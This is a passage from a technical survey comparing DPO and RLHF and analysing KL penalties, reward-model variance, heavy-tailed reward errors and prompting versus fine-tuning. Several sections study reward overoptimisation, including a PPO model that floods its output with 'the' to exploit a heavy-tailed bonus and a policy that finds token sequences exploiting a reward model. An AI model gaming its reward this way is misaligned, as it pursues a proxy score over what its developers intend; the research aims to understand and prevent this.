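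This argument holds only if training uses no other source of information, such as new human labels on the fresh samples, a verifier, or a reward model built on a different pretrained network. The inequality limits what an ideal learner could extract from the data, but real training may extract much less. Swamy and colleagues set out to explain why RLHF-style training often beats DPO in practice, as it did in their own experiments.

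One possible reason is that the two sets do not match. OpenAI trained the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, against a reward model with 6 billion. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens with unlimited data when either network is too limited:

| | Language model can represent the best policy | Language model cannot |
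|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
| Reward model cannot | DPO at least as good | Either can win; equal if the two sets match |

The data-processing argument explains the bottom left cell, where a poor reward model discards information that DPO would have used. In the top right cell, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose log-ratios best predict the comparisons, which may be a different policy. Shi and colleagues prove that running DPO on fresh samples does not always close this gap. In small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, they froze part of the policy or most of the reward model, and the results agreed with the table.

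### Responses missing from the data

The DPO loss on a comparison depends only on the policy's probabilities for the two responses compared, relative to the reference model's. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference model assigns two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero. The dataset has one comparison, which favours the first response over the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for these two, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is lowest whenever $b = 0$. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first. RLHF cannot produce that policy, because its optimal policy assigns zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference model. Xu and colleagues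 conclude that the solutions of RLHF are a proper subset of the solutions of DPO.

The example depends on a certain preference and a probability of exactly zero. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object in *The Importance of Online Data* that constructions with certain preferences need an infinite gap in reward, and a language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. But the problem remains without either extreme. Suppose labellers prefer the first response 70% of the time, $\beta = 1$, and the reference model gives the third response a probability of 0.001. Every policy that keeps the first two responses in a ratio of 7 to 3 minimises the loss. One such policy gives them about 0.70 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.07 and 0.03 and puts 0.90 on the third.

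The log-ratios of this last policy imply a reward for the third response that is 8.8 points higher than for the first. A separate reward model with the same scores would fit the comparisons equally well, and optimising it would lead to the same bad policy. So Swamy and colleagues' equivalence still holds here, in the sense that both methods have the same set of solutions. The methods differ in which of the many solutions that fit the comparisons equally well they are likely to reach.

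Song and colleagues argue that RLHF has an advantage over DPO because developers usually clip or normalise the reward model's output, while DPO's log-ratio is not limited in this way. If all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective can be at most $2R/\beta$ nats from the reference model, whereas DPO sets no limit on this distance. RLHF also computes its penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty grows as soon as the policy starts producing the third response. The DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so a shift towards any other response doesn't change it.

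They turn this into one guarantee for DPO and one for RLHF. If the learned reward, whether explicit or a log-ratio, has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, the policy falls short of the best possible value of the objective by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Here $C$ measures coverage, or how well the reference model's samples represent what the policy might produce. For DPO, $C$ is the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all policies and responses. For RLHF, $C$ takes into account only policies within $2R/\beta$ nats of the reference model, so it is never larger and may be much smaller. If no finite $C$ exists for DPO, some policy that meets the error requirement scores minus infinity on the objective.

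Both guarantees are too loose to be useful numerically. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible responses of 50 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most about $10^{-235}$ and the constant for DPO is at least about $10^{235}$. For RLHF with scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can still reach 20 nats, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on KL divergence alone permits exponentially large probability ratios. The theorems show which method should be safer when data are limited, but not by how much.

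One test partly supports this mechanism. Song and colleagues added to DPO a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples, which needs no new labels or reward model. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts, the divergence from the reference model fell from 45 to 27 nats, and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 42% to 46%. The method still did worse than PPO, and Swamy and colleagues treat this as evidence that poor coverage is only part of the explanation.

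### Why a policy may be harder to learn than a reward

Reading a reward off a policy is easy. One adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens under the policy and subtracts the same sum under the reference model. Going from a reward to a policy is much harder, because a language model has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists. If $s$ is the prompt with the text so far and $a$ is a possible next token, the target policy is

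$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s, a)}\Big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

The average is over every way the reference model might finish the response after $a$. Suppose that after one opening word, 10% of continuations score 2 and the rest score 0, while after another word every continuation scores 0.4. At $\beta = 1$ the averages of the exponentiated reward are 1.64 and 1.49, so the target favours the first word even though its continuations have half the average reward. Working out the target at each token is a planning problem, and a policy must store the answers in its weights, whereas a reward model only has to judge the finished text.

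Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. One can recognise a good route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy can only produce one if it picks the right direction at every cell. Teaching the policy this directly from comparisons between routes would require comparisons that cover all those cells.

Swamy and colleagues use this asymmetry to propose that RLHF works better than DPO when checking a response is easier to learn than generating one. The reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then computes the complicated policy the rule implies. RLHF therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. They also prove that RLHF restricted to a set of simple rewards $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ gives the maximum-likelihood policy among those that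 are optimal for a reward in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$. This holds if the language model can represent that policy and the reward implied by the policy is itself in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$.

This does not contradict the data processing inequality, because the advantage comes from a preference for simple rules, not from extra information about what labellers want. When the two sets match, there are as many rewards as policies to choose from, so by a standard counting argument both should need the same amount of data. Swamy and colleagues therefore need an extra assumption, and they rely on the observation that large neural networks tend to find simple functions first. If their hypothesis is right, the advantage of RLHF should disappear for very short responses, for rewards as complicated as the policy itself, and with unlimited data. Their experiments agreed with the first two predictions.

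Shi and colleagues prove that a separate reward model can be more accurate than DPO for two-token responses whose true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error can fall to the order of $k \log d / n$. For DPO, no estimator can do better than the order of $d/n$ once $n$ is large, because averaging over continuations mixes the reward with the reference model and makes nearly all the features matter. They cite a measurement that puts $k$ at 4.2% to 7.5% of $d$. With 4,096 features, and ignoring constants, the reward model's error would be 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller, a useful but modest gain. Achieving that smaller error requires an estimator that searches over subsets of features, which is impractical for large $d$. The proven error bound for the practical alternative is too loose to establish any advantage at the sample sizes where the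 limit on DPO applies.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a DPO model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to generate them. This challenges one possible explanation for why, in several earlier studies, DPO's log-ratios ranked unseen responses less accurately than a separate reward model did, namely that DPO must learn both tasks. Log-ratios can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the probability of a correct response rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model is right once in a billion attempts and $\delta/\beta = 5$, the new model ranks every correct response above every incorrect one but still generates a correct response less than once in six million attempts.

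They confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A model with a billion parameters learned to distinguish valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy using log-ratios, but it never generated a valid route. A separate reward model reached 98.0% accuracy.

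They attribute the usual accuracy gap instead to how log-ratios depend on wording. Raising the log-ratio of one response may do little for another that has the same meaning but different tokens, while a separate reward model scores an internal representation that the two responses may share. In their tests, separate reward models did better on paraphrases or translations of responses seen in training, but log-ratios did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

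This weakens the claim that DPO ranks responses less well because generating them is hard, but it leaves open whether a DPO policy is harder to learn. The model that could not produce a single valid route had learned an accurate reward without becoming a useful policy. Reinforcement learning on the same log-ratios at the same $\beta$ would not have improved it, because the model is already exactly the policy that this training would aim for. To improve it, a developer would have to lower $\beta$ or increase the gaps in reward.

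### Accurate scores that are too close together

The remaining assumption, exact optimisation, leaves out a cost of having a separate reward model. In an earlier paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still make training extremely slow. The policy gradient depends only on differences in reward, so it is close to zero when the responses the policy produces all get nearly the same score.

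Consider four responses that a policy gives with equal probability, and two invented reward models:

| | True quality | Accurate model | Rough model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| Response C | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Response D | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Variance of the scores | | 0.000125 | 0.065 |

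If the policy has one adjustable parameter per response, the policy gradient at first raises true quality 12 times as fast with the rough model as with the accurate one. The KL penalty makes the difference permanent, since at $\beta = 0.1$ the target gives response A a probability of 97% under the rough model but 29% under the accurate one.

The general theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward, true or proxy, by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward model's scores over the initial policy's responses, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. A second theorem shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one, if the inaccurate model scores one good response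 much higher than all others. Both proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the second proof also assumes a separate parameter for every response.

Rescaling would solve the problem in the table. Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 23 gives them the same spread as the rough model's, and training would then improve true quality faster than with the rough model. But a reward model may use most of its range on responses that the policy almost never produces, such as gibberish, and give the common ones similar scores. Standardizing all its scores would then still leave the common responses close together.

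Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a strong reward model as the true reward and putting all scores on a common scale. A perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11 raised the true reward much more slowly than reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of these imperfect models even worked better than training with the true reward. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect model and could even fall.

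Best-of-n avoids this difficulty because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. For policy gradients, the best reward model also depends on the policy. The same reward model can give widely different scores to one language model's typical responses and almost identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that the reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between initial policies.

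## Theory: when a KL penalty fails to protect against a wrong reward

By the time of InstructGPT, the only reason OpenAI gave for the KL penalty was to protect against a flawed reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty can do this depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

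They split the proxy reward into the true reward $v$ and an error $\xi$:

$$r(x,y) = v(x,y) + \xi(x,y)$$

The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the target formula equals $e^{v/\beta} \times e^{\xi/\beta}$. If the error is independent of the true reward under the reference model, the true reward therefore has the same distribution under the target as it would with a perfect reward model, and the error only adds divergence. For example, if $v$ and $\xi$ are independent and standard normal, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the average true reward rises by 2 at a divergence of 4 nats, while a perfect reward model would give the same gain at 2 nats.

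Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case the true reward under the best policy grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero, provided that $v$ has no upper bound and both parts are light-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$, and light-tailed otherwise. (Strictly, the limit needs tails thinner than any exponential, like those of the normal distribution, because otherwise $Z$ becomes infinite at small $\beta$.)

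### What heavy tails change

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. Such a policy moves a probability of $c/t$ onto responses that score above a high threshold $t$, which raises the average proxy reward by at least about $c$. If the reference model's responses score above $t$ with probability $p_t$, the divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/p_t)$. Under a heavy tail, $\log(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases, while the reward gain stays at about $c$.

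For example, moving a probability of 0.001 onto responses with a total prior probability of $10^{-12}$ costs

$$0.001 \log \frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999 \log 0.999 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

The gain depends on how large such rare errors are. If errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the top $10^{-12}$ of them exceed 27.6, and the average error rises by about 0.03. If they follow a Pareto distribution with index $k$, the chance that an error exceeds $t$ is $t^{-k}$. With $k = 1$, the top $10^{-12}$ of errors exceed $10^{12}$, and the average error rises by at least $10^9$.

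| Distribution of errors | Gain from moving 0.001 onto a prior probability of $10^{-12}$ (0.02 nats) | Gain from moving $10^{-6}$ onto a prior probability of $10^{-18}$ (0.00003 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.03 | 0.00004 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Pareto, index 1 | at least $10^9$ | at least $10^{12}$ |

The theorem requires the proxy reward to have a finite mean under the reference model. A Pareto distribution with index 2 meets this condition, but one with index 1 doesn't. The score must also depend only on the finished text, as it does in RLHF. This part of the result doesn't need the error to be independent of the true reward. To show that the true reward doesn't improve, Kwa and colleagues also assume it is light-tailed. A policy with a very small KL divergence from the reference model must then have nearly the same average true reward. If the true reward is heavy-tailed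 as well, a small divergence limits neither the average proxy reward nor the average true reward, so the true reward may or may not improve.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With heavy tails the penalised objective has no maximum, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both grow, possibly along with the true reward. A response with probability $10^{-12}$ would almost certainly not appear in a few million samples, so a policy gradient could not reinforce it. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post on the same result, objected in the comments that rewards large enough to change the policy would stand out as outliers during training. The reply was that this is true of current methods but might not be true of future ones whose rewards people may be unable to inspect.

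Training can reach extreme errors in the reward when small steps lead to them. Kwa and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model with PPO, adding a heavy-tailed bonus to the reward that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5 nats. The model first used "the" slightly more than usual, then filled its responses with it, and the proxy reward passed $10^9$. Capping the reward would have prevented this.

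Heavy-tailed reward errors are a problem for best-of-n too. In simulations with independent errors, the true reward of the selected sample kept rising up to $n = 65{,}536$ when the errors were normally distributed. With most of the heavier-tailed distributions, it peaked at an $n$ of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions. Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but the result for Llama's texts matters more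 because policies start from a language model.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail of the reward distribution, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, but it was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama. That policy's average reward would be less than 0.03 higher.

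This is good evidence against the extreme case in the theorem, but 16,000 samples are too few to tell us much about events with a probability of $10^{-12}$, and the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. A reward model with a limited input length has a highest possible score, so in practice the danger depends on how high that score is. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* reports maximum scores below 100 for two reward models. If the maximum is 100, moving 0.001 of probability to the highest-scoring outputs could add only about 0.1 to the average.

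### Errors that depend on quality

Overoptimisation happens in practice even though open reward models appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption is what fails. In their example, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher scores does not give ever higher quality, because the highest scores come almost entirely from middling responses. (They give the limit of the true reward as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, since selection still favours the best of the middling responses.)

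Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one that the reference model gives 99% of the time and a bad one that it gives 1% of the time, and the reward model scores the good one 1 and the bad one 2. At $\beta = 0.2$ the target gives the bad response 60% of the time, and at $\beta = 1$ about 3%. No value of $\beta$ brings it below the original 1%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) generalises this by writing the reward as a weighted sum of a true part and a spurious part, both of which the target favours. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage without correcting the reward, and recommends correcting the reward itself.

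### A stronger penalty for fixed data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak even when rewards are bounded and heavy tails play no part. They consider training on a fixed set of comparisons, which includes both DPO and RLHF with a reward model that never receives new labels. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much the reward model's error can grow as the policy moves away from the reference model, whose responses supplied the comparisons:

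$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{error}|\big] \le \sqrt{C_\pi}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\text{error}^2\big]}, \qquad C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

More comparisons shrink the second factor. The first factor measures coverage. The quantity $C_\pi$ equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, defined here as half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$ over the reference model's responses. Moving 0.001 of probability onto responses with probability $10^{-12}$ under the reference model adds only 0.02 nats to the KL divergence but raises $C_\pi$ from 1 to about a million. A KL penalty therefore barely discourages a change that could multiply the average error by a thousand.

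Their remedy is to add a chi-squared penalty. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under KL alone can make a response up to 22,000 times more likely than before. With both penalties the limit is 11. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because chi-squared alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward can then no longer be read off the policy as in DPO. The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with

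$$\phi(z) = z + \log z, \qquad z = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and clips the difference between the two scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, making a response 100 times more likely raises its implied reward by 0.46 in DPO and by 10.4 in χPO, so a modest gap in reward no longer justifies such a large change.

With $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen $\beta$, the true reward of the χPO policy falls short of that of any chosen policy $\pi'$ by at most a constant times

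$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi'} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $R$ is the range of the true reward, $V$ limits the gaps between implied rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Only the coverage of $\pi'$ matters, whereas Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO depended on the worst coverage of any policy. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the compared responses come from the reference model, and that the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C_{\pi'}$, which is unknown in practice. For $R = 5$, the factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000, so the bound is useful for comparing methods rather than predicting results. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have this kind of guarantee if preferences need not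 follow a single score.

An example with four possible responses and 100 comparisons shows the difference. The reference model gives a safe response (true reward 0.5) 50% of the time, an excellent one (reward 1) 0.5% of the time, a terrible one (reward 0) 0.5% of the time, and a worthless one (also 0) the remaining 49%. The comparisons may well include neither the excellent response nor the terrible one, and the reward model may then confuse them. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model trained with DPO gives the terrible response 60% of the time and gets an average true reward of 0.20, less than the reference model's 0.26. A model trained with χPO gives it 3% of the time and averages 0.47. Raising $\beta$ to 0.22 would increase DPO's average to 0.42, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which DPO fails at every value of $\beta$.

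They also trained a model with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge its summaries against a baseline:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO is far more robust to a poor choice of settings, but the same $\beta$ gives it a stronger total penalty than DPO, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference model. The results don't show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

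### Replies and alternatives

A KL penalty can work with fixed data if the algorithm also accounts for uncertainty in the estimated reward. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract an amount from each estimated reward that reflects its uncertainty, then apply the ordinary KL penalty. This method needs good coverage of only the best policy. They also prove that a KL penalty always needs some coverage, whereas chi-squared and similar penalties need neither coverage nor the subtraction. However, they judge policies by the penalised objective, while Huang and colleagues judge them by true reward alone, so the guarantees aren't directly comparable. Estimating uncertainty for a large network also relies on heuristics. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization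 under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the approach to forward-KL penalties.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes over-optimization to the data rather than the choice of divergence. DPO-style losses act like a reverse-KL penalty when the responses come from the current policy, but not when they come from an old dataset. Fresh labels may remove the need for a stronger penalty. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) cites a proof that if labelling continues throughout training, a KL-penalised learner can use its current reward estimates as they are, and its total shortfall on the penalised objective grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

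None of these results covers heavy-tailed errors. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives guarantees for a reward model that can't represent the true reward exactly, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, address them with Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as its limit at order 1:

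$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

The order-2 divergence is a logarithmic version of chi-squared. The change that produces a KL divergence of 0.02 nats produces an order-2 divergence of 13.8 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any order above 1, limiting the divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward, provided that the chance of a reward beyond $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to scale, for some positive $\theta$. This condition allows many heavy-tailed distributions but excludes Pareto distributions. The theorem does not guarantee that the true reward improves.

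To test this, they made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and used a stronger reward model as the judge. Under a KL penalty, the judge's scores rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 they usually rose and levelled off. All runs used $\beta = 1$, which makes the Rényi penalties stricter than the KL penalty, so part of their benefit may come from this strictness rather than from the form of the penalty.

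In another experiment, a policy searched for token sequences that exploit an unmodified 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the rewards became heavy-tailed. This makes Kwa and colleagues' measurements less reassuring, because a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text may produce heavy-tailed rewards once a policy starts to exploit it. But their theorem concerns tails under the reference model, and these heavy tails appeared under a policy trained to attack the reward model.

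## Theory: prompting and fine-tuning as conditioning one distribution

Developers can approximate the target distribution by changing a model's weights, by drawing many samples and discarding most of them, or by putting a prompt before the user's input without changing the weights. If a prompt could always produce the same distribution as RLHF, no part of the training would be essential.

### One target, two sets of candidates

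Let $s$ be a prefix that comes before every user input $x$, such as a system prompt. For a target $\pi^*$, prompting and fine-tuning solve these two problems:

$$\text{prompting:}\quad \min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s, x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{fine-tuning:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

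Prompting and fine-tuning both search for the distribution closest to the target, but over different sets of candidates. Prompting can reach only distributions of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s, x)$, one for each prefix, while fine-tuning can reach any distribution the network can represent with some setting of its weights.

This formulation is derived from two papers, though neither states it. Korbak and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a search for the weights that bring a policy closest to its target, which no weights may be able to express exactly. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats prompting as a search for the prefix with which a frozen model best predicts samples from a target. This search minimises forward KL, whereas tuning a prompt to raise a KL-penalised reward minimises reverse KL, as above.

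The penalised objective can therefore score a prompt in the same way as a trained policy. In the earlier example, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose a prompt changes the probabilities to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. At $\beta = 1$ it scores 0.54, close to the maximum of 0.56. A prompt that shifts the probabilities further, to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, has a much higher expected reward but scores −0.01, which is worse than the score of 0.35 with no prompt.

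### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein and colleagues start from an idealised account of pretraining. Each training sequence comes from some task $\tau$, which is a distribution over sequences, and tasks occur with probability $P(\tau)$. The model sees the sequence but not the task. The best possible predictor of the next token $x_n$ is then a mixture:

$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

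The mixture averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the text so far. Any other model's extra prediction loss equals the KL divergence from the mixture to that model. A sufficiently flexible network trained to convergence must therefore behave like the mixture.

For such a predictor, a prompt is evidence about which task is under way. It changes the weights from $P(\tau)$ to

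$$P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\, P(\tau)$$

and leaves the tasks themselves alone. Genewein and colleagues show that a near-optimal prompt exists if the target is a single task and pretraining gave that task some probability. A long enough prefix then concentrates the posterior on that task.

For example, suppose a predictor has trained on coins whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, its forecast for the next flip is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. To make it predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, one can give it a prefix of 100 flips with 20 heads. Its forecast is then 21/102, or 0.206, and another head raises it only to 0.214. With a prefix of only six flips, one of them heads, the forecast is 0.25, and another head raises it to 0.33, because so few flips leave much more uncertainty about the coin's chance of heads.

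Prompting can fail when the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances of each. The right forecast starts at 0.5. After one head, the second possibility has a probability of 0.8, so the right forecast is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The uniform-prior predictor starts at 0.5 only if its prefix has equal numbers of heads and tails. With $h$ of each, its forecast after one head is $(h+2)/(2h+3)$, which is at most 0.67 and falls towards 0.5 as the prefix gets longer. No prefix gives the right forecasts, and longer balanced prefixes make them worse:

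| Flips seen after the prefix | Right forecast for the two-coin mixture | Predictor with no prefix | Predictor with a balanced 20-flip prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 6 heads, 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The balanced prefix is strong evidence for a fair coin, but neither of the two coins in the target is fair. More generally, if the prior and the likelihood are both log-concave (a standard kind of single-peaked function), the posterior also has a single peak, whatever the prompt.

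Some predictors escape this limit. If pretraining used only two kinds of coin, or no coins with a bias between one third and two thirds, a balanced prefix can leave both possibilities open. Genewein and colleagues construct another predictor that reads its prefix as a program for computing the desired mixture. They call this construction artificial, but a large language model may work more like it than like the coin predictor, since a developer can write "choose one of these two characters at random and stay in character". They also consider Solomonoff's universal predictor, a theoretical mixture over all computable distributions. For each of these distributions, some prompt makes the predictor approximate it, but the prompt may have to be very long, and whether short ones suffice is an open problem.

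The other limit applies to new tasks, because no evidence can raise the probability of a task to which pretraining gave zero probability. To count as new, a task must also require behaviour unlike that of every task in the mixture, so a coin with a bias that never came up in training does not count. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what would count as new for frontier models, because nobody can write down their training distribution.

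### Soft prompts and weight changes on coin flips

A language model turns each token into a vector. A soft prompt supplies tuned vectors directly, and these need not match any token. Genewein and colleagues compared soft prompts with ordinary prefixes and with several ways of changing weights. They pretrained a small transformer, the network type behind current language models, and an LSTM, an older recurrent type, on sequences of 100 flips from random coins. They then tuned each network on sequences of 50 flips from a target and tested it on 200-flip sequences. Each prefix had six positions, so they could try all 64 ordinary prefixes.

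When the target was the single coin with a 20% chance of heads, soft prompts made both networks predict as well as possible, and so did several of the methods that changed weights. Two other kinds of tuned numerical prefix did not, and neither did the best ordinary prefix.

For the two-coin mixture, soft prompts helped but did not reach the best possible performance, even with 25 positions. Tuning all the weights did reach it. On the transformer, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, also reached it. The networks were therefore capable of the right forecasts, but the soft prompts did not elicit them.

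The Bayesian theory doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, because pretraining doesn't include such inputs. A soft prompt even made an untrained transformer predict the two-coin mixture fairly well, although performance fell quickly beyond 50 flips. The prompt could not have been selecting a learned task, because the network had not learned any. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

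These networks had one layer and two possible tokens, so they could be compared with exact Bayesian answers. But Genewein and colleagues list several reasons why a large language model may depart from the Bayesian ideal, including limited data, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation.

### What a prefix can change inside a transformer

Transformers pass information between positions by attention. Each position assigns weights that sum to 1 to itself and the positions before it, then takes a weighted average of vectors computed from them. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, work out what happens to this average when a single tuned vector comes first. If a position gives the prefix a share $\alpha$ of its attention, its output changes from $t$ to

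$$t' = \alpha\, v_s + (1 - \alpha)\, t$$

where $v_s$ is a vector that depends only on the prefix. Suppose a position had given 60% of its attention to one word and 20% to another. If the prefix takes half the attention, those shares become 30% and 10%, still in a ratio of three to one. The prefix can pull the output in a fixed direction, but it can't make the position attend more to the second word than to the first. Changing the weights can.

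In one test, a one-layer transformer sorted ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Tuning a one-vector prefix instead gave 0% accuracy, because the network still attended to the smallest digits first.

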